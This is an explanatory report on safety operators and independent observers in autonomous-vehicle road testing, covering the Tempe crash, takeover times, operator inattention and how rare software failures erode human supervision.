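# Safety operators and independent observers in autonomous-vehicle testing

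## What safety operators and observers do in a road test

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle in place of a human driver. Developers test these systems on public roads long before they are ready to drive alone. During these tests a safety operator, usually in the driver's seat, watches the system and takes over when it fails. Companies and regulators also call this person a safety driver, a test driver or a vehicle operator. Some test vehicles carry a second person. An observer is anyone assigned to watch the vehicle's behaviour, whether or not that person can reach any controls.

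When the driving system fails, the safety of everyone else on the road depends on an operator who may have had nothing to do for hours and must notice and correct the failure within seconds. Operators do not always manage this. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat.

### Why developers test on public roads

Testing on public roads exposes a vehicle to situations that nobody thought to stage on a closed track. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, combines simulation, closed courses and public roads in its testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) argues that road testing yields some of the most direct measures of how a vehicle performs within its operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions the system is designed for, including road types,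 speeds, weather and times of day.

California has made the progression law. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a developer must test with a safety driver and then test driverless before applying to offer a commercial service, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Before the first phase, the DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the developer to have tested the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California roads in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than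 9 Million Test* (2026).

Because the software is unfinished, the argument for allowing it on a street has to depend on the operator. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), a paper on monitoring operators' alertness, accepts that argument only if the operator is trained and responds promptly, and the failures are of a kind that a human supervisor can manage. An alert operator has time to correct a car that drifts slowly towards the kerb, but may not have time to correct one that swerves at speed, however good the training.

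### A test shift

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) sets out how a shift should run. The consortium is an industry group and its guidance is voluntary, so actual shifts may fall short of it.

The day starts with a briefing. Managers tell the crew what has changed in the software since their last trip, its known limitations, the route and the weather forecast. The crew walks round the car and checks the tyres, lights and sensors. The procedure starts again whenever the crew, vehicle or trip changes. The briefing covers software changes because operators predict what the software will do from its past behaviour, and a new version can make those predictions wrong.

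The operator sits in the driver's seat and has the usual steering wheel, pedals and gear selector. While the system drives, the operator's only responsibility is to ensure safe operation. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, lists three things the operator watches: what is happening around the vehicle, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system reacts to its surroundings. Some test vehicles have no conventional driver's seat. The operator of the low-speed shuttle in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) monitored the road and could manoeuvre the vehicle by hand with a controller.

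For early-stage testing, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people on board. A co-driver, who may be a technician or an engineer, watches the system's status and helps track the surroundings so that the operator can concentrate on safety. The company should define each person's role, but both must feel free to speak up about anything. In an ordinary car, the co-driver has no pedals, so they can intervene only by speaking up.

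The consortium bars both of them from using personal phones while the system drives, and restricts conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle. It also recommends equipment that monitors the operator's alertness and gaze. It suggests a baseline of a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, but acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for this job. It points to the limits for airline pilots, truck drivers and train crews as guidance on total hours, though those jobs involve more active work.

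After the test, the crew reports to the engineers. The log should contain anomalies in the system's behaviour, traffic and road conditions, events that nobody had met before, and every unplanned intervention with its outcome. Operators cannot log failures they did not notice, so these go unreported unless they end in a crash or appear in the vehicle's recordings.

Operators run some physical risk. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, mostly after aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, which relays TechCrunch's review of workplace-safety records. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days. Operators can do little when a false alarm slams on the brakes, because the jolt comes before they can react.

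### Two jobs: preventing harm and recording failures

An observer can intervene to prevent harm and can record failures so that engineers learn how often the system fails. These two jobs conflict because a prompt intervention keeps engineers from seeing what would have happened next.

The shuttle trial shows the conflict. Its operators encountered several safety-critical malfunctions, learned the patterns, and began to take manual control when they expected another. This was right for the passengers, but each early takeover left it unclear whether the shuttle would have failed on that occasion. The manufacturer refused to disclose its operational data, so the account in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* rests on what the operators observed. An outsider could not have told from the number of incidents whether the vehicle or the operators had improved over the months.

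Other arrangements favor the record over safety. An observer taking notes in the back seat may keep an excellent record without protecting anyone. An operator who waits a moment to see whether the software will recover also improves the record, but increases the risk to anyone in front of the car.

Waymo tries to recover the lost evidence through counterfactual simulation, a simulation of what the vehicle would have done had the operator not intervened. It starts from a disengagement, a switch from automated to human control that either the operator or the system can start. In the procedure Schwall and colleagues describe, engineers give the driving software the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration from just before the switch, together with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few simulated seconds. They check whether its path would have overlapped with the recorded path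 of anyone else. If so, they replace the recorded path with a model of how that person would have reacted, since a driver behind a braking car would normally brake too. If contact still occurs, they estimate how severe it would have been. They use the version of the software that was on the vehicle that day, because a later version would have been improved using what was learned from the event.

The results show that a good operator can prevent many collisions that would otherwise appear in the crash record. Waymo's study covered 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and 2020. It lists 47 contacts, including minor ones. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in simulation, so the crash record alone would omit more than 60% of them. Waymo did not expect severe or life-threatening injuries from any of the 47. The figures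 come from the company's own models, and its researchers call such simulations informative but not definitive. Even so, a simulated estimate seems much better than leaving the prevented collisions out of the count.

### Disengagements, hazardous failures and misses

Disengagement counts are a poor measure of how often the system fails, although they are easy to collect and California published them for years. Most disengagements have nothing to do with danger. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of them. Definitions also differ. Schwall and colleagues apply the term to every switch out of automated mode. California's older rule, as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium quotes it, covered only switches that followed a failure of the technology or that safe operation required. The California DMV now describes the same rule as having covered any deactivation,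 including routine ones. The consortium avoids the term. Companies may have interpreted the rule just as differently, so comparing their counts would not reveal much.

California is replacing these counts with reports of system failures, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. These reports are closer to what matters, but they arguably leave a gap, because software can work as designed and still misjudge what a pedestrian is about to do. The state will also collect hard-braking events, which the California DMV proposed to define as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Instruments can detect these events even if nobody on board is paying attention, but they will not record one when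 a car fails to brake at all.

The quantity that engineers would like to know is the rate of hazardous failures. A hazardous failure is an action or omission of the automated driving system that would lead to a crash or near-crash if nobody intervened. The miss probability is the chance that an operator or observer fails to catch one. It comes in two versions, which are worth keeping apart: the chance of failing to detect the failure, and the chance of failing to act on it correctly in time. An operator can see the pedestrian perfectly well and still brake too late. With the version that includes acting in time, the relation is simple:

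rate of crashes and near-crashes from system failures = rate of hazardous failures × miss probability

If a system fails hazardously once every 10,000 miles and its operators miss one failure in 100, one failure gets through per million miles. A better system that fails once every 100,000 miles, but has tired operators who miss one failure in 10, would have the same rate. The two programmes would look equally safe to bystanders, but without operators the first system would have ten times as many hazardous failures per mile as the second.

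The same invented figures show that a clean record can mean little. Over California's minimum of 50,000 miles, the worse system would fail hazardously about five times, and the chance that its operators would catch all five failures is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%. The state therefore needs more evidence than mileage, and it also asks for an assessment of the operational data and a description of the safety case, the developer's structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

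### Two meanings of "independent"

People who want more assurance than one operator can give often ask for independent observers, and the word has two meanings.

Two observers are statistically independent when a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Low sun can undermine this independence in a test car because it dazzles everybody looking through the windscreen. One can multiply the observers' miss probabilities only if they are independent. In that case, if each observer misses one failure in 10, one in 100 would get past both.

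Organisational independence requires that whoever judges safety does not answer to those who gain from a favourable verdict. A house buyer who relies on the seller's surveyor does not get an independent judgement, even if the surveyor is competent.

Observers can be likely to miss different things without being independent of the company, and the reverse is also possible. Two employees who watch different camera views in different rooms may well miss different things, but they still share an employer who would like good news. Two outside auditors have no obligation to that employer, but if they watch the same feed from a dirty camera, the dirt hides the same parts of the scene from both.

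Organisational independence also comes in degrees, because an evaluator that does not answer to a company may still depend on it for data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, does not answer to Waymo. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS could calculate this only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, and other companies do not, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

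### Test vehicles, driver assistance and driverless services

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat remains the driver and must supervise throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and at Levels 4 and 5 it should not need a person to take over.

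California DMV distinguishes a Level 2 car from a Level 4 prototype by what the system can do or what its makers intend it to do, so the presence of a human monitor does not turn a prototype into a driver-assistance car. The two can feel much alike from behind the wheel, since in both the car drives and a human watches. The people differ more than the cars, because the owner of a driver-assistance car has usually had no special training, gets no briefing after an update, decides whether to take breaks, and reports to nobody. Studies of inattentive owners are still relevant to test operators, who do the same sort of monitoring, but selection, training and enforced breaks should give the operators some advantage.

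A driverless service has nobody in the driver's seat. Staff elsewhere may help as remote assistants, who advise the vehicle in situations it cannot handle, or as remote drivers, who steer and brake it. Driverless testing comes between supervised testing and commercial service. The driver's seat is empty, but the developer is still assessing the system and, in California, may not charge passengers.

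In late 2026 several American developers were working both with and without operators. Waymo's safety research covered more than 220 million miles without a human driver by July, Axios reported, and Transdev still employed test drivers for the company in September. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds vehicles without steering wheels, but its test drivers were also riding in modified Toyota Highlanders. They said these were still braking too hard in July, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Tesla had recently launched its Cybercab robotaxi service, Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* noted in September. In late November Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro announced driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area after almost a year with a driver behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *Uber and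 Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area*, counts Nuro among only six companies that California allows to test without a driver.

In vehicles that still carry an operator, the protection depends on how many seconds a hazardous failure leaves, how many a person needs, and what happens to attention after weeks with few failures. It also depends on whether a second observer catches what the first one misses, and whether it helps if the two cannot talk to each other. These questions can be investigated, as can which of the arrangements in use gives the most protection, how a developer can measure the probability of a miss without waiting for crashes, and how an outsider could tell a sound test programme from one that has avoided crashes by luck.

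## How many seconds an operator has, and how many are needed

An operator catches a hazardous failure in time only if the takeover time is no longer than the available time. The takeover time is how long the operator needs to notice the hazard and act. The available time runs from when the hazard comes into view to the last moment when braking or steering would still prevent the crash.

### The steps of an intervention

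An intervention has five steps. The operator notices the hazard, realises that the automation will not handle it, chooses a response, and moves a hand or foot. Then the vehicle has to slow down.

The second step occurs only in supervision. A person driving by hand who sees a pedestrian step out knows that the car will not slow unless they brake. An operator has to give the automated driving system some time to act, because it handles most such encounters correctly, and an operator who took over every time would simply be driving the car. This wait uses some of the few seconds the operator has for all the steps.

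Someone driving by hand can also act earlier than a safety operator. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who model how an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road would respond, distinguish staying out of a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. A driver who sees somebody hesitating at the roadside can stay out of the conflict by easing off the accelerator. An operator cannot ease off without taking control, so as long as the system stays engaged, the operator is left with only the later and harder task of avoiding a collision.

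An operator who reacts promptly can still choose the wrong response. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists an earlier Uber incident in which an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had strayed into the operator's lane, steered away, and hit a parked car.

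Operators can reach the controls faster if their hands and feet are already close. Uber required its operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The operators in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* had a worse setup. They sat on a backup seat without a backrest, and the button that restarted the shuttle was awkward to reach. The vehicle's status screen was above their heads, and they could not check it and watch the road at the same time.

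### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV equipped with Uber's automated driving system was heading north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph, the speed limit. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The NTSB used the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator to reconstruct what followed.

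| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches on a long curve | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 ft ahead; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown object; the software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves the curve, 243 ft from the point of impact; the software expects the object to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
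| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The object is partly in the car's lane; the software plans a path around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and withholds braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still withheld | Looks up |
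| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Each change of classification had wiped the software's record of where the pedestrian had been, so it never predicted that she would keep walking.

The time an attentive operator would have had to react depends on when she would have noticed the pedestrian. The pedestrian was in clear view from 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then still on the curve, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their own lane. NTSB therefore allowed that even an attentive operator might not have noticed the pedestrian until the road straightened at 3.9 seconds. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same SUV spotted a stand-in from 637 feet away.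 This showed that the street lighting was adequate, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so we cannot infer how soon an operator at 44 mph would have noticed the pedestrian.

NTSB then calculated how long the operator had to start braking. On that road the car could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared, which would stop it from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. Subtracting this from the time to impact left the operator about 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve (1.8 using the rounded figures), or 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection. NTSB summarised the range as 2 to 4 seconds and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

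The subtraction is stricter than it needs to be. The time to impact assumes that the car keeps its speed, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground. It is better to work with distances:

available time = (distance to impact − braking distance) ÷ speed

At 44 mph a car covers about 64.5 feet per second, and at 0.92 g it stops within about 70 feet. That leaves 173 of the 243 feet, which the car would cover in about 2.7 seconds. This calculation is not the NTSB's, and it assumes the brakes reach full force at once, which they never quite do. The real limit after the curve was probably between 1.9 and 2.7 seconds.

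The operator used none of this time. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five seconds, a lapse that NTSB called a typical effect of automation complacency. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, long enough for any one of them to use up all the time available after the curve. Uber banned phones, but it asked operators to log unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, with no more than one or two touches while the car was moving. Looking at the tablet was permitted, but it would take up the same time as looking at a phone.

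On the same assumptions as before, full braking from one second before impact would have cut the speed at contact from 44 mph to about 13 mph, and from half a second before, to about 32 mph. Slowing down also gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled, and found that braking from 1.4 seconds before impact would have avoided contact in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that the car could have braked later than the stopping calculation implies and still avoided the collision.

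### How long an operator can afford to wait

In those 2.7 seconds, the operator has to wait to see whether the car will brake, and then brake if it doesn't. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. They had nothing to judge, so this is a rough minimum for the braking movement. That leaves about 1.8 of the 2.7 seconds for an operator to notice the pedestrian and decide that the car is not going to brake, or about one second under the NTSB's stricter limit.

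Often an operator's only clue that the car will not brake is that it has not braked by the point where it normally would. The later a system normally brakes, the later this clue arrives. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 44 mph and can stop in 70 feet under maximum braking. If the system normally slows at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, it should begin about 212 feet away, and an operator who feels nothing at that point still has 2.2 seconds before it is too late to stop. At 5 metres per second squared, the threshold in California's proposed definition of hard braking, the system would begin at 127 feet, and the operator would have 0.9 seconds. At 7, the most that Uber's software would apply, the operator would have 0.3 seconds.

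These are calculations, and a real operator has other clues, such as a display or experience of how the system usually behaves. Still, they suggest that a system that routinely brakes late and hard may avoid every obstacle for months, yet leave its operator almost no chance of catching the one time it does not brake at all.

Uber's procedures used up time at this step in two ways. According to the NTSB, the company expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. The software also withheld braking for a second after detecting an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the operator a chance to take over. The car gave no alert when that second began. During that second, the operator was therefore supposed to be giving the car time to act, while the software was leaving the braking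 to the operator.

### Takeover times in experiments

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, measured from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the situations differed. The slowest came from drivers who had been given a 60-second countdown and saw no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations (usually a collision within 8 seconds) and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate how fast drivers can take over from how fast they feel they need to. The urgent figure is the relevant one for a test operator facing a pedestrian.

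What the driver was doing beforehand also mattered. In comparisons within the same study, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the harm from a phone may therefore come from having to put it down, though the Tempe operator was probably not holding hers and was still looking away from the road.

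A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) reviews both takeover time and performance, and cites the finding that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly and perform better. The meta-analysis measured only time. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note this caveat themselves and add that individual drivers can be much slower than the averages.

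This second caveat is important because collisions happen to slow drivers rather than average ones. Suppose that takeover times in an urgent situation have a mean of 2.25 seconds, a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds, and a long tail of slow responses (a log-normal distribution). The standard deviation is assumed to be 40% of the mean, which is between the 28% in the stop-sign experiment and the 47% in the countdown experiment. About 9% of drivers would then take over too late with 3.5 seconds available, about 25% with 2.7 seconds, and about 60% with 1.9 seconds.

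The exact percentages aren't reliable, but the miss probability evidently changes a great deal within the range NTSB gave for Tempe. If the operator could have noticed the pedestrian only after the curve, "likely" seems to slightly overstate the chance of a full stop, at least for drivers like those in the experiments. The word is easier to defend if it also covers a slower, less severe impact, or if the operator's foot was already hovering over the brake.

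### Drivers who watched and still crashed

A driver who never takes over has no takeover time, so average takeover times can leave out the worst outcomes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments that included such drivers. The 106 participants supervised a system that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limitations did not prevent these crashes.

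According to the paper, these drivers completed the first step of an intervention, seeing the object, but failed at the second, realizing that they had to act. Some drivers might reasonably choose to run over a bag, so the 28% does not measure the share who would ignore a pedestrian. Even so, the result suggests that tracking where an operator looks cannot guarantee safety, because a gaze monitor would have detected nothing wrong with these 21 people before the collision.

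*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) compares the responses of drivers who crashed with those of drivers who avoided the obstacle. It also considers how far the drivers trusted the system and whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Its 76 drivers appear to be the same ones, so the paper adds detail but is not a second confirmation. Some drivers struck the obstacle with their hands already on the wheel.

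Keeping hands on the wheel may still help drivers who do respond. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent experiment in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures, those without an alert, when the system required their hands on the wheel. The two results are compatible because having hands on the wheel shortens the movement but doesn't help a driver who has not realised that a movement is needed.

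Lee and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to the Tempe situation than most because it involved urban streets, pedestrians and darkness, and drivers received no takeover alerts. The 48 participants drove a moving simulator at 30 mph. Each made four drives, covering manual and hands-off automated driving by day and at night, with six events per drive. In half of the events, a pedestrian or an oncoming car crossed the driver's path, leaving 2 to 4 seconds before a collision, and in the other half it stopped short of the path.

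The researchers told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard on the road. Participants therefore had no reason to wait for the car, and the second step should have taken no time. They still made their first manoeuvre later than when they drove by hand. Most people driving by hand reacted before a potential hazard became an actual one, while those supervising tended to react afterwards. Some of the delay therefore seems to come from not already being in control, whatever the operator believes about the system. If so, training operators to distrust the software would remove only part of the delay.

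After dark, participants detected hazards later and were less likely to react to them at all, but their response times did not differ significantly.

### From ordinary drivers to trained operators

Almost none of this research used professional safety operators, and the conditions differ from a test shift in ways that mostly make the results look too good. The most important difference is that participants were usually warned by a takeover request. Only 34 of the 520 averages in Zhang and colleagues came from conditions without one. In studies that compared conditions with and without a request, the request cut takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average.

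The paper's comparison within studies is fairer than its means across all studies, which show the opposite pattern, at 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 with one. The studies without a request were nearly all about Level 2 systems, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road, while studies with a request more often gave drivers something else to do.

A silent failure also lacks a clear beginning. Experiments measure reaction time from the moment the obstacle appears or the alarm sounds. In Tempe, the software misjudged the pedestrian repeatedly over more than four seconds, and there was no obvious moment in that period when a watching operator should have reacted. Disengagement records can show how long an operator took to respond to an alert, but if there was no alert, nothing on board marks when the operator should have noticed the failure.

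Participants in experiments also get practice at taking over. Drivers in the pooled studies were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Lee and colleagues' participants met 24 events in one session, half of them requiring action, whereas a test operator may go weeks without a dangerous one. The pooled studies also can't establish how a long shift affects takeover times, because many did not report how long the automation had been driving. Only 5 of the 129 studies took place in a real car.

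Other differences favour the trained operator. In 377 of the 520 conditions, participants were occupied with another task when they had to take over, and the meta-analysis excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel. An operator with no phone, eyes on the road, and hands and feet near the controls should be quicker than these drivers in the physical part of the response. It is hard to tell how much quicker, because there are few measurements of trained operators catching silent failures.

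About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB, an alert sounded because the automation was disengaging, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. This is close to the average for ordinary drivers. One takeover with no apparent emergency is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that professionals respond in a fraction of the time. The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had completed Uber's training, which lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies that crossed the road as jaywalkers would. She was well prepared for a jaywalking pedestrian, but she was not looking when one appeared.

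Trained operators do seem to learn to start earlier. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a study by Chu and colleagues of 26 safety drivers, who braked and steered in anticipation, took over early, and passed on informal knowledge about where the software went wrong. The shuttle operators described earlier did much the same. An operator who already knows that the vehicle mishandles a certain junction has made the difficult judgement before arriving and only has to carry out the movement. Anticipation does not protect against failures that nobody has seen before.

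Crash records suggest that when safety operators fail to prevent a crash, they more often fail to take over at all than take over too late. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), sorted frontal impacts by whether a safety driver was present and what the automation was doing. In the category for stationary and other objects, the automation was still engaged in 14 crashes with a safety driver on board, and the driver had intentionally disengaged it in 5 others. The driver had therefore not taken over in roughly three out of four of these crashes. The count leaves out collisions that operators prevented, so it cannot give a miss probability.

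A developer can also lengthen the available time, for example by telling operators to intervene sooner. Uber's software had no provision for jaywalkers, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Telling operators to take over whenever a pedestrian was in the road away from a crosswalk would have removed the second step from the Tempe sequence, but it would also have caused many unnecessary takeovers.

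The other way is to drive more slowly. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had cut its maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, with the same brakes, an operator who notices a pedestrian 243 feet ahead has about 6.0 seconds to start braking, compared with 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. The extra 3.3 seconds is longer than the average takeover time in experiments with urgent takeovers.

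## How attention changes when the automation rarely fails

Slowing down gives operators more time to brake, but this helps only if they are watching, and operators of reliable software have little to watch for. If a shift covers 150 miles, an operator whose car fails hazardously every 10 miles sees about 15 failures a day. At one failure every 1,000 miles, the operator sees one about every seven shifts. At one every 80,000 miles, failures are more than 500 shifts apart, or over two years of full-time work.

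An operator's attention can lapse for two reasons while waiting for a rare failure. In vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. In automation complacency, people check an automated system less because it has been reliable. Rest should relieve a vigilance decrement, but it may do nothing for complacency, because a rested operator still remembers that the car has never made a mistake at this junction.

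### Tired watchers and trusting ones

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the vigilance decrement after the Royal Air Force asked for research on it. In the experiments he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), participants' only task was to watch a pointer step round a blank clock face and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. The double steps did not become harder to see, so the decline came from the participants.

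Unlike Mackworth's participants, those in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had automation to rely on. In half-hour sessions of a simplified flight simulation, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When the gauges were their only task, participants were good at catching failures in both conditions.

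Busy people seem to shift their attention away from anything that appears to work without them. This is often sensible, but it leaves them unprepared when the automation fails. Test operators should be less vulnerable than the 1993 participants because watching is their only duty, but people who only have to watch tend to find something else to do.

### Inattention in automated vehicles

Google saw attention lapse in 2012 and 2013, when it let employees who had not worked on its self-driving software supervise a system that steered and controlled speed within a freeway lane. The employees had received two hours of training, and they knew that the system was experimental and that Google was monitoring them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) reports that cameras recorded every one of them being clearly inattentive at some point. Some used personal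 devices at length, and some fell asleep at the wheel.

Incautious behaviour appeared in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but in only 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes. Part of this gap arises because longer sessions leave more time for a lapse. A constant lapse rate could produce both percentages if the short sessions lasted about six minutes and the long ones nearly an hour, so the figures alone do not prove that people became less careful as a session went on. The pattern was evident within two weeks of use, which is more worrying. Google's drivers were also ordinary employees, and Waymo cites the trial as one of its reasons for building a car that needs no driver.

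The trial mixes fatigue, which makes people fall asleep, with trust in the car, which is probably why someone picks up a phone on a freeway. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, some drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it, which suggests that misplaced trust can do harm even when drivers keep their eyes on the road.

Later experiments have also found the vigilance decrement in automated driving. According to *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, people who monitored the road for hazards showed stress and declining performance similar to those in traditional vigilance tasks. They found the work demanding, which casts doubt on the idea that operators lose focus simply because the job is too easy. The size of the decline may be different in a test vehicle because dangerous events are far rarer there than in a laboratory.

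The closest study of professionals at work comes from Linköping, Sweden, where three automated shuttles run at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a nearby suburb. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight operators there. The operators wore eye-tracking glasses and rated their sleepiness every five minutes for about an hour near the start of one afternoon shift, and again for about an hour near the end. In a separate study two years later, operators at the site rated their sleepiness and stress before and after each shift for two months.

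The operators were seldom sleepy. About 27% of shifts followed less than six hours of sleep, but only about 1% of the sleepiness ratings over the two months reached the researchers' threshold for sleepy. The eye-tracking results were worse. The researchers had chosen six places on the route and decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at each. The operators missed 21% of the required checks to the left, 38% of those to the right and 58% of those behind the vehicle.

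Tiredness does not explain this very well, because the operators divided their glances almost the same way at the end of the shift as at the beginning. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators relied too heavily on the vehicle, could not sustain attention for long periods, or both. Overreliance seems more likely because the glances changed so little over the shift, and particularly because the shuttles had been running for more than a year.

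Operators who missed a glance did not necessarily miss a failure, since an eye tracker cannot measure what they noticed in their peripheral vision. However, there were anecdotal reports from outside the study sessions of shuttles running red lights and hitting obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, so the operators evidently did not step in every time. Other test programmes may do worse, because this employer had hand-picked its operators for their health and dedication and already managed fatigue well.

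### Why better software can make testing more dangerous

If operators check less when failures are rare, improving the software reduces failures but makes operators more likely to miss those that remain. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its operator as one system. Its rate of unmitigated failures, those the operator does not successfully handle, is the automation's failure rate times the operator's miss probability. The same relation gives the rate of crashes and near-crashes. They add that the miss probability tends to rise nonlinearly as the failure rate falls, and they divide a system's development into five regions.

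| How often the automation fails | What the supervisor can do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently and dangerously | Stop the test and send the car back for development | The car should not be on a public road |
| Moderately often, but it mostly works | Stay attentive, because another failure is probably seconds or minutes away | Choosing and carrying out the right response, and eventual fatigue |
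| Infrequently | Lose focus, then respond late or wrongly | Failures are still common enough to be dangerous |
| Very infrequently, and the system detects most of its own failures | Cope with most failures even if fairly disengaged | Whether the warning comes early enough |
| Essentially never | Stand by in case that expectation is wrong | Nobody can easily tell how well the supervisor would perform |

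The dangerous period between early, unreliable software and mature software has been called the "valley of degraded supervision". An example with invented numbers shows how it could arise. Suppose that early software fails every 10 miles and its operators, who expect trouble, miss one failure in 100,000, so that one failure per million miles goes unmitigated. Later software fails every 1,000 miles, but its operators have relaxed and miss one failure in 100. One failure per 100,000 miles then goes unmitigated, which is ten times the earlier rate, even though the software fails a hundredth as often.

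Better software makes testing more dangerous only if attention declines so sharply that the operator's chance of missing a failure rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In the example, failures become 100 times rarer, but the operator becomes 1,000 times more likely to miss one.

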